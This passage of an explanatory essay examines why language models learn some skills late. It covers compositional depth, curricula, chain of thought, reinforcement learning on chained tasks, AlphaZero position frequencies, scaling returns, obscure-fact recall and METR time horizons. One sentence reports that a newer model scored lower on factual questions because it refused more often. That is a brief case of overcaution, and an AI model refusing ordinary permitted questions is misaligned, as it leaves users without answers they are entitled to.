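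Models trained on ordinary text don't always manage to combine steps they can do separately. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models 18 two-step tasks, such as naming the opposite of an English word in Spanish, or giving the birth year of a film's director. They measured how often a model failed on the combination when it got each step right separately. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, this compositionality gap was between 20% and 100%, depending on the task.

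The gap shrinks slowly as models grow. On four of the tasks, it fell from 72% to 39% between the Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and from 74% to 49% between the OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 32 billion. For Llama 3, it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. So even a model with hundreds of billions of parameters may know both facts but fail to chain them if it has to answer directly.

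Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the models' correct answers with the logit lens, which converts the activity in a middle layer into probabilities over words as if that layer were the last. In the Spanish task, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. In the film task, the director's name never appeared, and the model seemed to go straight from the title to the year. Across all tasks, 82% of the examples clearly followed one of these two patterns. The route a model took was only weakly related to its accuracy. Models tended to take the direct route when the same shift led from the internal representation of the question to that of the answer in every example.

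The logit lens can miss a result that the network encodes in another form, but a second decoding method and an experiment that altered the network's activity both supported its finding. Finding the birth year of a film's director looks like a two-step task, but this model seems to do it in one step.

### A foothold at every stage

Depth is also cheaper when training rewards each stage on the way. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, worked out how much cheaper. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure.) In their simplest setting, the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random. The target depends on only a few of them, and the network has to discover which. Compare two targets:

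x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

x1x2x3

The product on its own is a parity, because it is −1 exactly when an odd number of the three inputs are −1. Both targets depend on the same three inputs.

For the sum, using x1 alone cuts a network's mean squared error from 3 to 2, because the target averages +1 when x1 is +1 and −1 when x1 is −1. The effect of x2 then becomes detectable. Among examples where x1 is +1, the target averages 2 when x2 is +1 and 0 when x2 is −1. Using x2 as well cuts the error to 1, and adding x3 cuts it to 0. For the product alone, the target averages 0 for any values of x1 and x2, so the error stays at 1 until the network responds to all three inputs together.

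Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the leap of a function. Put its terms in the best order for learning, and count how many new inputs each term adds to those already found. The leap is the largest of these counts, so it is 1 for the sum and 3 for the product. If the network sees one fresh example at each training step, the number of steps it needs grows with the number of inputs as

d^(max(leap − 1, 1))

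apart from logarithmic factors. That is d for the sum and d² for the product, or 100 against 10,000 when d is 100, before constants that the formula leaves out. A product of four inputs takes d³ steps, about a million, whereas a sum that builds up to the same product one input at a time still takes about d. Even one intermediate term makes a large difference. The target x1x2 + x1x2x3x4 has a leap of 2, which brings the order back down from d³ to d.

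The researchers conjecture that this holds for fully connected networks in general, apart from exceptional targets. They proved it for two-layer networks with a different kind of random input and a modified training procedure. In a simulation with 100 inputs, they trained a network on a sum of four terms. The terms used 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the inputs, and each included all the inputs of the one before. The error dropped suddenly several times, with long plateaus in between, as the network learned to use one new group of inputs after another.

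The formula is consistent with the failure of the networks that Michaud and colleagues trained only on a parity of 16 bits among 64. It gives about 64^15, or 10^27, examples for that parity, compared with about 260,000 for a parity of four bits. These are only rough estimates because the formula describes growth for large d, but the networks received 2 billion samples, far fewer than 10^27.

On this account, the amount of training a skill needs depends mostly on the largest gap between one rewarded stage and the next, rather than on the length of the chain of dependencies itself. A model can learn a skill with 14 parts fairly quickly if some training text rewards each part as soon as the model has learned the ones before it. A skill with only four parts can take much longer if none of the parts help until the model has all four.

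### Easier examples first

The intermediate terms in these sums work as a built-in curriculum, a sequence of lessons from easy to hard. Yao and colleagues tested an explicit curriculum on their invented people. They trained a model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop questions. With this curriculum, the model reached perfect four-hop accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Learning three-hop questions took 40,000 of them instead of 200,000. Each added hop multiplied the number of questions needed by 2 or 2.5 instead of 10.

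When the researchers mixed in the same easier questions from the beginning, for the same total number of training steps, the model still needed 2 million four-hop questions. Each skill was used equally often under both schedules, so rarity can't explain the difference. The researchers found that in staged training, first-hop lookups formed early in the shallow layers, and later stages added further lookups above them. A network trained on all the questions from the start has to build the whole chain at once.

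Training on the parts of a composite task doesn't always require a schedule that presents them first. In the parity experiment of Michaud and colleagues, most networks learned the composite task when examples of it and its parts were mixed at random. This is probably because a network can learn a four-bit parity from that parity's own examples quickly enough to master the parts first anyway.

Developers usually shuffle pretraining documents, but the order within each document remains, so a textbook chapter still explains the parts before the whole. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, tested whether the order within a sequence matters, using arithmetic modulo 59. In the composite task, the network had to compute b to the power of a^x, inferring a and b from examples in the same sequence.

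One group of models trained on sequences that each contained ten examples of a^x, ten of b^x, and then four of the composite. The other group trained on the same examples with the same weight, but each sequence contained only one task. On new pairs of a and b, the first group could do the composite task before seeing an example of it in the test sequence, and the second group could not. The intermediate values were also easy to read from the first group's middle layers and much harder to read from the second's. The first group failed when the researchers switched to a different a and b just before the composite examples.

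However, the second group also became accurate after enough composite examples. The arrangement of the text affected how the networks solved the task more than whether they could solve it. Networks that had only four examples of each part and 16 of the composite mixed the two methods.

A model can produce its own training answers for harder problems. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained a small transformer to find routes through one-room grids, then joined rooms with corridors and used the model's own routes, linked together, as the answers for larger grids. After twelve rounds of this training, a model that had started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that had started at 79.9% averaged 19.4%. The model's errors on single rooms carry over into the answers it trains on for larger grids, so low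 single-room accuracy limits how much it can improve.

In the same paper, a language model learned 119 variants of text-processing commands individually and practised chaining all but 30 of them. On new chains of two to six commands, it got 88% right if every command had appeared in practice chains, 73% if one had not, and 46% if none had. Its skill at chaining carried over only partly to commands it had never practised combining.

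### Writing the steps out

Chain of thought changes what the network has to learn. A model that writes "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" before it answers has turned a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. The second question starts from a name in the text instead of a result computed in a middle layer. The network runs all its layers for each token it writes, and each pass can use everything written before it. A network with 12 layers that writes 100 tokens can therefore apply up to 1,200 layers in succession, although each pass still has only 12.

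A model that writes out its steps also doesn't need to practise a large share of the possible chains of facts. The larger world of Yao and colleagues contains 16 million possible four-hop questions but only 8,000 facts. A model that writes every intermediate name needs to know those facts and how to move from one to the next.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison of finished models fits this. On the same four tasks, the compositionality gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek's models, at 41% for the non-reasoning model and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written steps, because the models differ in other ways and o4-mini may have had access to tools.

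Long tasks remain hard even when a model writes out the steps, because errors still accumulate along the chain. The difficulty also depends on how the steps are connected. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a written solution as a network of dependent steps arranged in a single sequence. If each step uses only the result just before it, there is one possible order and the model can work from the latest step. If the task splits into branches that later merge, the model must find the right results among everything it has written and combine them.

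### Reinforcement learning on composed problems

A model must also learn to write useful steps. One way to teach this is supervised training on examples of good reasoning. The other main method, reinforcement learning, doesn't require anyone to supply the steps. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

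Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether this can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They invented names such as "func_16" for 25 functions on strings of letters, for example removing the vowels or repeating each character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does, and after that it saw only the names. The researchers then trained it on some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others. The model could write out its reasoning throughout.

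Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on three or more functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs brought accuracy to 64% on new pairs, and raised it from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to pairs, the usual supervised alternative, brought accuracy to 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions.

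The mistakes on three-function problems changed too. Before training on pairs, the model usually ignored one of the functions or misread their order. Afterwards it never ignored the composition, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong. So the model could already apply the functions individually but had not learned that the task required all of them. A fairly small amount of the right training fixed this problem, which was not due to a lack of layers or of practice with the individual functions.

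Composition still reduced accuracy after training. If errors were independent, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per function and 51% on three functions, well above the 30% that the model achieved. However, some of the functions lengthen the string, so later steps may be harder than earlier ones.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. A model that had learned the puzzle's basic skills but had practised composition only on strings solved 35% of problems with three numbers, compared with about 17% without the string practice. A model that had practised on strings but lacked the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

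Later work has repeated the central result with other models and tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of the functions in patterns of combination that were absent from all the training data, and reinforcement learning again did better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts, while fine-tuning on correct solutions helped early and then stopped helping.

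*Composition-RL* (2026) came closer to ordinary use by joining existing problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. At every model size, training on these pairs led to higher accuracy on chains of three problems than training on the original single problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 46% to 74% at 8 billion, from 70% to 80% at 14 billion, and from 58% to 78% at 30 billion.

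Training on the parts alone usually isn't enough. He, Li and colleagues had models insert and delete items in data structures such as lists and search trees. Reinforcement learning on single operations improved those operations but did little for sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest on a task with branches that merge, where models that had practised only single steps did those almost perfectly but soon fell to near zero on the whole task. Practice on whole tasks helped considerably, although accuracy still dropped sharply as the problems grew. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on skills they had practised separately but almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together.

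*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also used Countdown, and separated an expression's depth from its number of operations. With four numbers, an expression such as (a + b) × (c − d) has three operations but only two levels, because the two brackets don't depend on each other. The expression ((a + b) × c) − d also has three operations, but it has three levels, because each operation after the first needs the previous result. During reinforcement learning, models mastered the shallow, balanced expressions before the deep, unbalanced ones. This supports the depth explanation, though pretraining may also have made some shapes of expression more familiar than others. Models continued to struggle more with right-nested expressions than with others of the same depth, so depth wasn't the only influence.

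### When no attempt succeeds

Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Yuan and colleagues gave their model 16 attempts at each problem and discarded problems on which every attempt failed, since there was then no successful attempt to favour. If the model had succeeded only once in 100,000 attempts, one pass through the 50,000 training problems would have produced about eight successes.

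A reward for the final answer alone gives no credit for partial progress, just as the target x1x2x3 gives none without its smaller terms. Shin and colleagues showed this on a version of the string task. After a small transformer had learned chains of one and two functions, they moved it directly to reinforcement learning on chains of five. It never produced a correct answer, and so received no reward, even when they doubled the number of tokens it could generate. They then gave another copy a short period of supervised training on five-function answers that the model had assembled from its own single steps. Only 77% of these answers were correct, but that was enough for reinforcement learning to then make steady progress.

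On short Python programs, where the untrained model already succeeded some of the time, the same preparation reduced the amount of generation needed for learning but wasn't essential to it. The prepared model reached 55.6% with half the generation budget, while the unprepared model needed the full budget to reach 54.3%.

The same dependence on early success may explain an apparent contradiction between studies. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with disguised symbols, then gave it reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five smaller ones. The model improved substantially if its supervised training had included chains of two, but not at all if it had learned only the smaller problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning lengthens chains but doesn't teach a model to chain in the first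 place, and noted the tension with the results on strings. In the string experiments, though, Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, and their model could already solve about 5% of three-function problems. A model that starts reinforcement learning on chains of three to five may have too few successes to learn from.

Some skills may not be combinations of what a model already knows. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Before reinforcement learning, they solved almost no problems that combined familiar features in new ways, and afterward they solved 60–70%. They still solved almost no problems with a new kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

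### Rare positions in board games

A model trained by reinforcement learning also meets some situations far more often than others, so we can't assume that pretraining supplies the rare skills and reinforcement learning the deep ones. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, examined AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a board position fell as a power of its rank, with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0.

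The rules of the games produce this pattern even without human players, because positions branch much as topics divide into narrower ones. When Connect Four is played at random, each of the seven positions possible after the first move occurs in one of every seven games on average, and each of the 49 possible after the second in one of every 49.

Neumann and Gros then measured how well networks of different sizes predicted the winner from each position. Larger networks did better overall, and the error was smallest on the most common positions and rose steadily with rank. Frequency mattered more than complexity here, since the common positions are also the harder ones. They occur early in the game, with many moves still to come, and the time a conventional program needed to work out the winner fell exponentially with rank.

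This is one of the few cases in which common skills are complicated and rare ones simple, so it is useful evidence for the rarity explanation. It is a limited test of depth, because there are so few early positions that a network can probably memorise who wins from each.

The results only partly fit the quantization model. The error changed gradually with rank instead of jumping, probably because positions aren't independent skills. The formula for the loss also requires frequencies that fall with an exponent above 1, but the measured exponents were at or below 1. When Neumann and Gros made the trained program choose its moves with more or less randomness, the frequency distribution changed. The rate at which playing strength grew with network size changed too, though not in the proportion the quantization model implies.

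In Oware and checkers, many games converge on the same few endings, so some late positions are unusually common. Above a certain size, larger networks played these games worse. Their extra capacity went into predicting these common positions better, and they predicted early positions less well, although the early ones matter more for winning.

Every game gives AlphaZero a result to learn from, while a language model facing chains of five functions can end up with no rewards. But the rules and its own play determine which positions AlphaZero meets. A developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning chooses the problems, and can present a rare skill as often as needed, provided a program can check the answers and the model sometimes gets one right.

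## What each explanation predicts for further scaling

Returns to scale are the gains in a model's skills from multiplying its data, parameters or compute by a given factor. The explanations for late learning make different predictions about how large these returns are and which users will notice them.

### What a tenfold increase adds

The table applies each theory's formulas to a single tenfold increase. In the rows for depth, each additional step multiplies the number of examples a network needs by b.

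| View | What grows tenfold | Arithmetic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity, α = 0.083 | Data | 10^(1/1.083) = 8.4 and 10^(−0.083/1.083) = 0.84 | 8.4 times as many skills, 16% less excess loss |
| Costly depth, b = 2 | Data | log 10 / log 2 = 3.3 | 3.3 more steps |
| Costly depth, b = 10 | Data | log 10 / log 10 = 1 | 1 more step |
| Costly depth, b = 25 | Data | log 10 / log 25 = 0.7 | 0.7 of a step |
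| Cheap combination | Parameters and data | 10^(−0.3) = 0.5, so the excess loss halves | Tuples twice as long |

The α of 0.083 was measured on the Pythia models in 2023 and is only an illustration. A larger α would mean fewer new skills but a bigger drop in the loss. The values of b come from different experiments. Chains of invented facts gave a factor of 10 per hop without a curriculum and 2 to 2.5 with one, and one version of the grammar with synonyms gave 25. At b = 25, a network needs three tenfold increases to gain two steps. In the last row, three tenfold increases take a model from single skills to 8-tuples, because each increase doubles the number of skills it can combine.

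The last row takes about 100 times the compute, because compute is roughly proportional to the product of parameters and training tokens. If a developer instead has ten times the compute and splits it evenly, the network gets 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data. It then learns about three times as many skills under the rarity explanation. Under costly depth, it gains 1.7 steps at b = 2 and half a step at b = 10. Under cheap combination, its tuples become 1.4 times as long. Training compute for the leading models has grown fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and one more step at b = 10 would take nearly three years.

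Theories that combine frequency and complexity predict that scaling will bring both rarer and deeper skills. In the grammar with 25 synonyms per symbol, ten times the data lets a network learn rules that are ten times rarer at the same depth, as well as rules one level deeper that are at least 2.5 times as common as the rarest rules it knew before. Because both gains arrive at the same scale, a benchmark that mixes the two would not separate them.

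### Why pretraining gains may look like a plateau

Under the rarity explanation, each increase in scale adds more skills than the last, but people use each new skill less often. In a January 2026 essay, Michaud uses this to explain why pretraining progress may seem to plateau even while the loss keeps falling along the same power law.

Suppose a network has learned the million most used quanta and α is 0.083. The least used of them helps on one token in 40 million. Training on ten times as much data adds 7.4 million quanta. Each of these helps, on average, on one token in 150 million, so a user could talk to the new model for years without using any particular one of them.

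Together, though, the new quanta cover about 5% of all tokens, and the next tenfold increase would cover another 4%. People would easily notice gains of this size if their requests resembled the training text. So the plateau argument works only if requests concentrate on common skills more than the training text does. If a quantum's frequency of use in requests fell as its rank to the power −1.5 instead of −1.083, the same 7.4 million quanta would help on only one token in 2,000. Such concentration is plausible, because people mostly ask for help with everyday writing, popular programming languages and well-known subjects, while the training text includes parish histories and parts catalogues. A specialist in one of these rarer subjects might see a large improvement that other users don't notice.

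A benchmark that tests only common skills can mislead, because once a model has learned them all, its score stops rising even if the model goes on to learn other skills.

By contrast, when many tasks need the same deep skill, a model improves at all of them together after a long delay. Suppose that many office tasks need a chain of six dependent steps, that a model can manage four, and that b is 10. Ten times the data takes the model to five steps, and it still fails at those tasks. Another tenfold increase takes it to six, and it improves at all of them. For most of this time, the extra spending on training would bring users no improvement on these tasks. To predict when the improvement would come, a forecaster would have to know b, how many steps the tasks need and how many the model can already manage.

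### Gaps behind a smooth loss curve

Michaud's essay argues that a smooth scaling law does not show that a network is learning everything it should, because a network could miss one quantum in every M, at all scales, and its scaling exponent would stay the same.

The formula for the loss shows why. Suppose that the network never learns the quanta whose rank is a multiple of M. As a share of the excess loss before any learning, what remains after the network has worked through the first n ranks is about

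M^(−(1+α)) + (1 − 1/M) · n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

The first term is the combined use frequency of the quanta the network will never learn. It doesn't depend on n, so it adds to the floor. The second term is the loss from quanta the network has yet to reach, and it falls as n^(−α), as it would without the gaps. With M = 10 and α = 0.083, the network would never learn a tenth of the skills, and 8% of the starting excess loss would remain. A researcher who fitted the curve would count that 8% as unpredictability in the language itself. The fits can't rule this out, since two formulas fitted to the Farseer runs give floors of 0.45 and 0.03.

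A deep skill is a natural candidate for such a gap, because a network may be unable to learn it until it has the parts, however often the skill would help predict the training text. The missing skill could matter a great deal and still have almost no effect on the average loss. Learning a skill that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000 would lower the average loss by 0.0002. The best fit by Xu and colleagues had a typical error of 0.008, which is 40 times as large. Yet if the skill were noticing mistakes in earlier work, the model might need it to finish a long task.

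The loss curve can be used to forecast average loss but very little else. It can't be used to predict whether a model will acquire a particular deep skill.

### Two kinds of mechanism

Michaud also guesses in the essay that pretraining at larger scale may mostly add mechanisms that a model rarely uses, while reinforcement learning adds mechanisms that are hard to learn but widely used.

The guess fits what each training phase rewards. Pretraining rewards any reduction in average loss, and a large network that already has the common skills can reduce it further by learning many rare ones. Reinforcement learning rewards solving whole problems. Breaking a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and abandoning failed approaches help with many kinds of problems, so a model that learns to do these things improves widely. Yuan and colleagues found that practice at composing string functions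 also helped a model with an arithmetic puzzle, as one would expect if the practice improved a widely used mechanism.

But these mechanisms may be learned late because examples of them are rare, rather than because they are hard. Published text mostly contains finished work, with the false starts deleted, so records of someone noticing an error and going back may be rare as well as difficult to learn from. If so, reinforcement learning would supply the missing examples, and its success would support the rarity explanation. AlphaZero's networks, which learned entirely from self-play, also predicted the most common positions best, so frequency still matters when a model learns from rewards.

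If the guess is right, larger pretraining runs would keep adding obscure knowledge at a steady rate. Reinforcement learning would bring improvements that most users notice, but only in areas where a program can check the answers.

### Remedies for rare skills and deep ones

A network that lacks a rare skill needs more examples of it. Suppose it needs 100 examples per skill, each 1,000 tokens long. A developer could cover a million rare skills with 100 billion tokens, or 1% of a training set of 10 trillion. The developer would need 100 trillion tokens to reach skills ten times rarer by collecting more ordinary text.

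Huang and colleagues suggest that raising the frequency of a target task might be more efficient than using a larger model. They separate the loss that a small model could eliminate with more data from the loss that would remain even with unlimited data from the same mixture. Either a different mixture or a larger network can reduce the second part. In the earlier example from their theory, the best network of width three kept only features of the common task. If the developer raises the rare task's share of the examples from 5% to 6%, the utility of its first feature rises from 0.05 to 0.06, above the 0.056 of the common task's third feature. The network then keeps the rare feature instead and does slightly worse on the common task, because it still has room for only three features.

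The developer also needs to know which skills are missing and find examples of them. Language models can write practice problems for skills they have, but they can't supply facts they never learned. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, had GPT-5 write factual questions at different levels of obscurity. About 82% of the questions belonged in the two easiest of seven levels, whatever difficulty the prompt asked for, and Li had to take facts for the harder levels from databases. A developer who wants to teach a model obscure facts would also need sources other than a model's output.

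For a deep skill, more examples of the whole task also help, but slowly. Yao and colleagues found that ordering the examples from easy to hard helped as much as collecting 20 times more of the hardest kind. He, Li and colleagues found, using operations on data structures, that extra training on the parts does little for a model that can already do them. Reinforcement learning on whole problems worked better, as long as the model sometimes succeeded.

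If a model can already carry out each step of a task, it can write the steps out without further training, but this uses extra tokens every time. For a task that a user sets once a month, this takes much less compute than training. For a task that comes up in millions of requests a day, it may be worth training the model to do more of the work in a single pass.

Writing out steps doesn't help much with an obscure fact, because a model can't work out a founding year that it never stored. Li compared 30 models with versions of themselves that reason before answering. Reasoning raised accuracy on factual questions for 18 of the models, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 percentage points. The benefit was largest on questions of medium obscurity and disappeared on the hardest. Reasoning probably helped models recall facts they had stored but couldn't easily retrieve.

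### Recall of obscure facts, by model size

Li's test also gives the clearest recent figures on how model size affects scores. It has 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels, which the models answered without search. One question might require the year a little-known institution was founded, and another a computer scientist's field and one paper or other item linked to that person. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score by 15.9 percentage points. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

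The gain was uneven across levels:

| Level | Smallest reference model that answers correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size not published | 8 points |
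| 7 | None | 2 points |

Most models already know the facts at the first level, and almost none know those at the last, so additional size makes the most difference in between. The rarity explanation predicts this pattern, with larger networks getting further along the same sequence. But part of the pattern comes from the test's design. Li assigned each question to a level according to which of six reference models could answer it, so larger models were bound to do better on the higher levels. The steady gain of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size also depends on how Li spaced the levels, and would be larger if the test had more questions at level 4.

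The design explains less of another result. Li asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. The Densing Law, a 2025 claim about language models in general, holds that the size needed for a given level of capability halves about every 3.5 months. On Li's test, that would mean a gain of 15 points a year at a fixed size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual gain was about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

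Li's explanation is that better training can compress a procedure but not an arbitrary fact. Even if a model can narrow an institution's founding date to a span of about 500 years, storing the exact year takes about nine bits. Estimates of how much a network can store range from two to four bits per parameter, so such a fact takes up perhaps two to five parameters in any design. This fits the quantization model's assumption that every quantum needs the same capacity. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but their total size predicted their scores better than the number of parameters used per token. The limit therefore seems to be storage, not the amount of computation per token.

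The absolute scores can understate what a model knows because refusals get no credit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Li also excluded questions whose answers a model could compute, and questions about AI researchers, whom training data covers unusually well. The test therefore measures how recall of hard-to-infer facts grows with model size, and these facts are only part of what pretraining teaches.

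Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured recall and rarity together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated system compared each reference with library databases, and another model judged whether it was relevant. For the 16 models that use all their parameters on every token, the quality of a model's references on a topic followed an S-shaped curve in

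1.48 · log P + 0.46 · log S − 5.19

where the logarithms are to base 10, P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of published works on the topic. A quality of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of zero. Solving for S, a 70-billion-parameter model needs a topic with roughly 220,000 works to reach that quality, and a 405-billion-parameter model needs one with about 800.

Below the threshold, models invent references. The smallest, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book listed with different years. Above the threshold, larger models recall less famous papers. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Smith and colleagues call this "coverage expansion, not uniform improvement".

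Even the largest models can score poorly on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models used for the fit. For facts this rare, they recommend letting the model search for the answer instead of storing it.

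Size and the number of works together explained 60% of the variation, so much of the difference between models comes from other factors, such as the choice of training text. The number of works is an imperfect measure of how often a particular paper appeared in a model's training data, since new works on a topic add new facts as well as repeating old ones. Smith and colleagues also couldn't vary frequency while holding everything else fixed, as Huang and colleagues did with their invented tasks. Their results do agree with Li's that pretraining at larger scale keeps adding rarer knowledge, which is what Michaud guessed about pretraining.

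### Task length is not compositional depth

The other half concerns hard, widely used skills, and the most cited record for these is the length of tasks that models can finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of software and reasoning tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

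*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If the number of hours measured compositional depth, this would be strong evidence against the depth explanation. Suppose an hour of work contains 20 steps, each of which depends on the one before. A 27-hour task then has 540 steps, 520 more than a one-hour task. In the experiments, the lowest estimate is that each added step increases the training needed by 14%. At that rate, the extra steps would multiply it by about 10^30. Training compute has grown by far less than that, so models can't have learned these tasks as one deep skill.

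The time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of its depth of composition. A person might take a day to put 500 addresses into a new format, although no address depends on another. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes a few minutes on paper, but it requires a long chain of dependent operations, and frontier models still can't do it without writing out steps. A task can also take a long time partly because the knowledge it requires is rare. A programmer might spend a day learning an unfamiliar software library, while a model that was trained on text about the library can skip that day.

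An agent working through a long task also doesn't have to hold the chain in a single pass through its layers. It writes files, runs programs and reads the results, so each new step starts from text. It is more likely limited by how often it makes mistakes that it doesn't correct. If every hour of work carries the same independent chance of failure, a one-hour horizon means a 50% chance per hour, and a 27-hour horizon means a 2.5% chance. A model could make all of this progress by becoming more reliable at steps it already knew. METR similarly suggested in 2025 that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. That could mean they have to learn how to combine steps, or only that their small errors add up.

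METR's estimates of time horizons are more reliable for the rate of growth than for the level. METR estimates how long a task takes humans by averaging the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in those times to the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

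The progress is also uneven in the way that Michaud's guess implies. METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. But Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference is one of degree.

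### Why no single explanation gets the credit

A 2025 model and a 2026 one differ in several ways at once. The newer model may have more parameters, different pretraining text, much more reinforcement learning, more tokens for reasoning on each task and better tools. Developers rarely publish enough about these changes for outsiders to separate their effects.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, which seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning played a large part. The measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

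*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, suggests that task length grew faster because developers quickly raised the compute they spent on reinforcement learning with checkable answers from very little to almost as much as they spent on pretraining. Once the two are equal, this source of growth runs out, since both can then grow only as fast as total compute. On this account, if the acceleration had ended soon, it would have brought the longer-term trend forward by less than a year. But task length was still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, so the acceleration had not ended by then. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or something else may have been driving the growth.

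Even the size of the acceleration is uncertain, because capability has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a person whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. These steps are equal on the scale that many indices use, but nobody would call them equal gains in mathematical ability. The essay also notes that index scores and time horizons could show the same acceleration because they share a measurement flaw. Doubling a time horizon from one hour to two may not be the same gain as doubling it from 10 hours to 20. The table above counts returns in skills and steps, and neither index scores nor time horizons can be converted into those units.

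Even if someone isolated the contribution of reinforcement learning and found that it accounted for most of the growth in task length, this would not decide between rarity and depth. Each reinforcement learning problem gives the model more practice with the skills it needs, making those skills less rare, and also rewards the model for completing the whole chain of steps.

Longer reasoning turns a deep task into a series of shallow ones, but it can also make up for rarity, as it did when o1 formed the less common kind of acronym in the tests of McCoy and colleagues.
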